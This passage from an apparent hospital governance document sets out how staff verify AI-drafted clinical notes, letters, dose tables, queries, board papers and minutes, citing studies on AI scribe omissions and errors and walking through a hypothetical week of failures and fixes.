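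| Letters to patients | Compare with the signed note; confirm who will read the letter | No wrong instruction, date or recipient, and no bad news that nobody has yet told the patient | The clinician who signed the note | The same clinician | Version with a serious fault in at most 12 of 400 test letters | The note used | The clinician may telephone urgent news and send the checked letter the next day |
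| Medicine-dose tables | Calculate every dose again from the formulary (the hospital's medicines guide) and the label of the product in stock, before seeing the draft | Every dose matches, including rounding and maximum doses | A second pharmacist, qualified in that field | The chief pharmacist | Version that set out 20 of 20 past tables correctly; a spreadsheet calculates the doses | Both sets of calculations | None; without an approved table, a pharmacist works out each dose |
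| Database queries for waiting-list reports | Run the query on 30 made-up patients with known answers; then read 20 real records it counted and 20 it left out | All 30 right, and a written reason for every patient left out | An analyst who did not write the query | The head of the information team | Version that got at least 48 of 50 past questions right | The query, the date of the data and the number of patients left out | Analysts may use an unchecked result within their team if they mark it |
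| Board papers | List the risks and options from the risk register and the board's request, then find each in the paper; trace every figure to its source | Every figure matches and no listed risk or option is missing | A manager from another department | The director who presents the paper | Version with no wrong figure in at least 19 of 20 past papers | The source of each figure | The director may present a late paper with unchecked figures marked, but the board may not decide anything on them |
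| Minutes of internal meetings | None beyond the note-taker's own reading | The note-taker corrects any mistakes they notice | None | The note-taker, who circulates the minutes | Any tool approved for internal information | The label "AI draft, not formally checked" | If someone who was not there relies on the minutes for a decision, the chair first checks the passage |

Five clauses apply to the whole table, and the clinical safety officer owns it.

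1. **Model change.** When the version or settings of a tested model change, staff stop using it for that output until it passes the row's test again. They also recheck anything it has drafted since the change.
2. **Absence.** Every checker has a named deputy who meets the same requirements. If neither is available, the output waits, unless the row's exception applies.
3. **Reported error.** Anyone who learns of an error in a released output tells the clinical safety officer the same day. The officer makes sure the patient is safe, has the error corrected with a dated note, and uses the check records to find similar outputs.
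4. **Reuse.** Text that someone moves into another document gets that document's check.
5. **Default.** For an output that isn't in the table, the person who uses it compares each fact with a reliable source and records which one.

The limit of 12 in 400 is 3 per cent. A scribe as error-prone as the one at Davis would have about 21 serious faults in 400 notes and would probably fail. If it fails, the hospital should keep typing its notes or find a better scribe.

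The letters row requires the checker to confirm who will read the letter, because models can misidentify the reader. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* describes a simulated test with teenagers' messages, some of which came from a parent or other proxy. GPT-4 recognised this 76 per cent of the time. Clinicians should also expect to edit the drafts, since *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals*, which covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies, reports that nearly all drafts needed editing in real use.

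The rows for queries, board papers and minutes are based on judgement, not studies. The main danger with a query is that it silently drops patients, such as everyone whose referral date is blank. This would make the waiting list look shorter than it is, so the analyst also reads records that the query left out.

### Consultation notes

A colleague with the transcript could find much of what a note omits. *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department* (Akhlaghi, Freeman and colleagues, 2026) studied 248 notes at a Melbourne hospital in 2025. The scribe drafted about 44,600 words, and the doctors added 18,140 and deleted 2,274. Of their 872 separate additions, 722 (83 per cent) concerned things already in the transcript. The study used a language model to compare the additions with the transcript, and one of its authors works for the scribe's maker.

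The other additions are why the clinician who was present must check the note. A transcript doesn't record a rash that nobody mentioned, a patient's unsteady walk or a conversation with a nurse in the corridor. *Actionable Feedback* (Jeong, Byun and colleagues, 2026) draws on 30,000 American consultations for which a commercial scribe drafted the notes. It estimates that more than 45 per cent of the edited notes contained at least one change that the model's inputs didn't support. All the authors have ties to Abridge, which sells a scribe, and the finding suits the company because it attributes edits to missing information rather than to a poor draft. Even if the true share were half as large, a colleague who had only the transcript would miss something in many notes.

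Omissions are hard to catch, even for the doctor who was at the visit. At Davis, one draft left out the patient's mention of weight loss, fatigue and a change of medicine, and the doctor rated the error 4 out of 5 for severity. Suppose a patient comes in about a painful knee and, while putting on his coat, mentions that he has lost weight. If the draft describes the knee fluently but leaves out the weight loss, nothing in it will remind the doctor. A better brand of scribe won't remove the problem, since all six scribes tested in *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes* left things out.

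The doctor therefore lists the main points of the visit before opening the draft, then looks for each one in the note. A list such as "knee, weight loss, stop ibuprofen, blood test" takes perhaps twenty seconds to write. The doctors at Davis typically reviewed a draft about four hours after the visit, even though they knew they were taking part in an assessment. Because the list relies on the doctor's memory, the hospital asks for it as the patient leaves, and for the full check before the end of the morning or afternoon session.

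How long this takes is uncertain. Akhlaghi and colleagues' assumed reading and typing speeds imply 2.3 minutes a note, while O´Kane and colleagues report an average of 4.5 minutes in simulations. *The Effect of Ambient Artificial Intelligence Documentation on Clinician Workload* (Kashiouris, Miner and colleagues, 2026) measured a median of 19.2 minutes of active editing with a scribe and 18.4 without in 14 American emergency departments. It did not assess accuracy, and emergency department notes probably differ too much from clinic notes for the hospital to use the figure. The hospital should time its own clinicians, and until then it allows 4.5 minutes.

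A clinic of 20 patients at 20 minutes each takes 400 minutes of an eight-hour day. Checking the 20 notes takes another 90 minutes, so the doctor would finish ten minutes late even without a lunch break. With 18 patients, the appointments take 360 minutes and the checks 81, which leaves 39 minutes for everything else. The hospital therefore limits a full-day clinic to 18 patients.

Managers will be tempted to raise that limit, since they bought the scribe to save time. In *Use of an AI Scribe and Electronic Health Record Efficiency*, clinicians with a scribe spent 1.8 minutes less on notes per appointment than a comparison group, or about 32 minutes over 18 patients. One more appointment and its note would use up most of that time. At the Davis rate, about one draft in an 18-patient clinic has a serious fault. If the doctor catches 80 per cent of these faults, roughly one a week gets into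 a patient's record, and a rushed doctor will miss more.

### Medicine-dose tables

Nurses on a children's ward use a dose table to look up how many millilitres of a liquid medicine to give a child of a given weight. For example, a made-up medicine has a dose of 10 mg per kilogram, up to a maximum of 400 mg. The ward's liquid contains 50 mg per millilitre, so a child of 12 kg needs 120 mg, or 2.4 ml.

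Suppose the author takes the strength from an old label that says 25 mg per millilitre. The table then gives 4.8 ml for that child and doubles the dose for every child. The volumes rise smoothly with weight and every sum is correct, so an experienced pharmacist could read the whole table and approve it. Under this row, the second pharmacist therefore checks the table against the formulary and the bottle in stock, not against the heading of the draft.

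Checking a sample of the rows isn't enough either. The table has 20 rows, covering weights from 6 to 44 kg in steps of 2 kg. If the author forgot the maximum dose, only the rows for 42 and 44 kg would be wrong, and a pharmacist who recalculated five rows at random would have a 45 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

There is little direct evidence on how often AI gets such tables wrong. The nearest is *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*, in which a scribe with a camera recorded simulated medication histories. It got 46 of 2,160 details wrong, about 2 per cent. It once recorded a strength of 145 mg as 160 mg, and it recorded a patient with a prawn allergy as having no known allergies. If a model got 2 per cent of doses wrong, about a third of 20-row tables would contain an error. This is only a rough guide, because copying details is a different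 task from calculating doses. The wrong ages in the German discharge summaries are another reason not to have the model do the arithmetic, and that study suggested calculating the age beforehand.

A second pharmacist must repeat the spreadsheet's sums because the spreadsheet can't be used to check which bottle is on the shelf, whether the dose is per day or per administration, or whether newborn babies need a different rule. The second person must be a pharmacist qualified in that field, since a clerk with a calculator could repeat the sums and still miss all three. If the two pharmacists' tables differ, both go back to the source rather than defer to the more senior of them.

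Recalculating the table takes 40 minutes, at two minutes a row. If nurses use the table for 2,000 doses before the next review, the check takes 1.2 seconds per dose, and few other checks in the hospital protect as many patients in as little time.

### Minutes of internal meetings

A formal check of minutes would take more time than it saved. If the hospital holds 30 internal meetings a week and each check takes 15 minutes, checking would take 7.5 hours of staff time a week. The readers were at the meeting, and most mistakes can be corrected with an email. This row covers only meetings about running the hospital. When a clinical team meets to decide a patient's treatment, its notes are part of the patient's record and need the same check as consultation notes.

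The exemption for minutes ends when someone who was not at the meeting relies on them for a decision. Hardly anyone reads minutes when they arrive, but a year later they may be the only account of what the meeting agreed, and any wrong sentence will by then look like a fact.

For example, a personnel officer might want to use minutes at a disciplinary hearing because they record that a nurse agreed to a new rota. First, the chair compares the passage with the recording, if one still exists, and asks the nurse and one other person who attended whether it is accurate. If they can't confirm it, the officer may not use it. A check a year later is less reliable than one the next day, because people forget. The hospital accepts this because nobody will need most of its minutes.

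### One bad week

In a hypothetical week, the scribe's vendor updates its model, a pharmacist and a rheumatologist fall ill, and a patient finds an error in her notes.

The update happens at noon on Monday, without notice. Overnight, a program compares the model versions in the day's records with the approved one, and on Tuesday morning the clinical safety officer learns that the new version drafted 240 notes. Clause 1 applies, so clinicians stop using the scribe and write their own notes, which makes Tuesday's clinics run late. They also recheck Monday afternoon's notes, about nine each, while they still remember the patients.

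The recheck finds four serious faults. One resembles a real error that *Transforming Cardiology with AI* reports from a Dutch heart clinic, where a patient described his cancer treatment and the scribe's draft included the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy". The same scribe had turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into the Dutch word for plant care, which any reader would notice, but the chemotherapy line looked like something a doctor might have written. By Friday the new version has passed its test with 9 serious faults in 400 notes, and the officer sends clinicians examples of its errors before switching it back on.

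On Tuesday the pharmacist who recalculates the children's dose tables is off sick. The same day, a supplier delivers a liquid twice as strong as the old one, so the ward's table now gives double doses. Under clause 2, the new table goes to a named deputy, who can't start until Wednesday. The row has no exception for using an unchecked table. Staff take down the old table, and a pharmacist works out each dose individually for a day. The clause works, although this is slow and the ward complains.

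On Thursday a patient opens her record online and reads that she should continue her blood-pressure tablets at the usual dose, although her doctor had told her to halve it. Under clause 3, the safety officer telephones her that afternoon and the doctor adds a dated correction. The officer also files an incident report, because NHS England wants hospitals to report safety concerns through local systems that feed a national one. Concerns about the device itself go to the MHRA.

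The record shows that the old version drafted the note nine days before Monday's update, which everyone blames. The doctor checked the last 14 notes of that clinic in 11 minutes, or 47 seconds each. Managers had booked 22 patients into a clinic limited to 18. The row was worded adequately, but nobody had followed it. The doctor no longer remembers the visits, so he rechecks the other 13 notes against prescriptions and test requests, and finds a scan that he promised but never ordered. The chief executive, who can overrule the booking office, takes over enforcing the limit.

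The rheumatologist, who is ill, left 11 drafts unchecked on Monday evening and will be away for three weeks. Clause 2 calls for a deputy who meets the same requirements, but the row requires the clinician who was present. Nobody else was, so no one qualifies as her deputy and the drafts must wait. One of them mentions an urgent blood test that she had not yet ordered, so the delay could harm that patient, though acting on unchecked drafts could harm others.

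The hospital adds this wording to clause 2:

If the clinician who was present cannot check a draft by noon the next working day, another clinician in the same specialty reads it that afternoon for anything urgent. The draft stays marked "unchecked", and nobody acts solely on it. Within three working days, the second clinician compares it with the recording, the prescriptions and the test requests, and phones the patient about anything that affects treatment. The second clinician then writes a new note in their own name, stating what they could not confirm. The absent clinician reads that note when they return. The hospital keeps the recording until someone has signed a note.

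The last sentence requires a change to the scribe's settings. O'Kane and colleagues note that products differ in how long they keep recordings, and that automatic deletion is preferable where appropriate. This hospital's scribe used to delete recordings after seven days, whether or not anyone had signed the note. It now deletes them on signing, and the hospital updates its data protection assessment because some recordings will be kept longer.

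Some findings can't be recovered even with the new wording. The rheumatologist examined one patient's hands without saying what she felt, so neither the draft nor the recording contains the result. Her colleague writes "joint examination not recorded" in the new note and asks the patient to come back.
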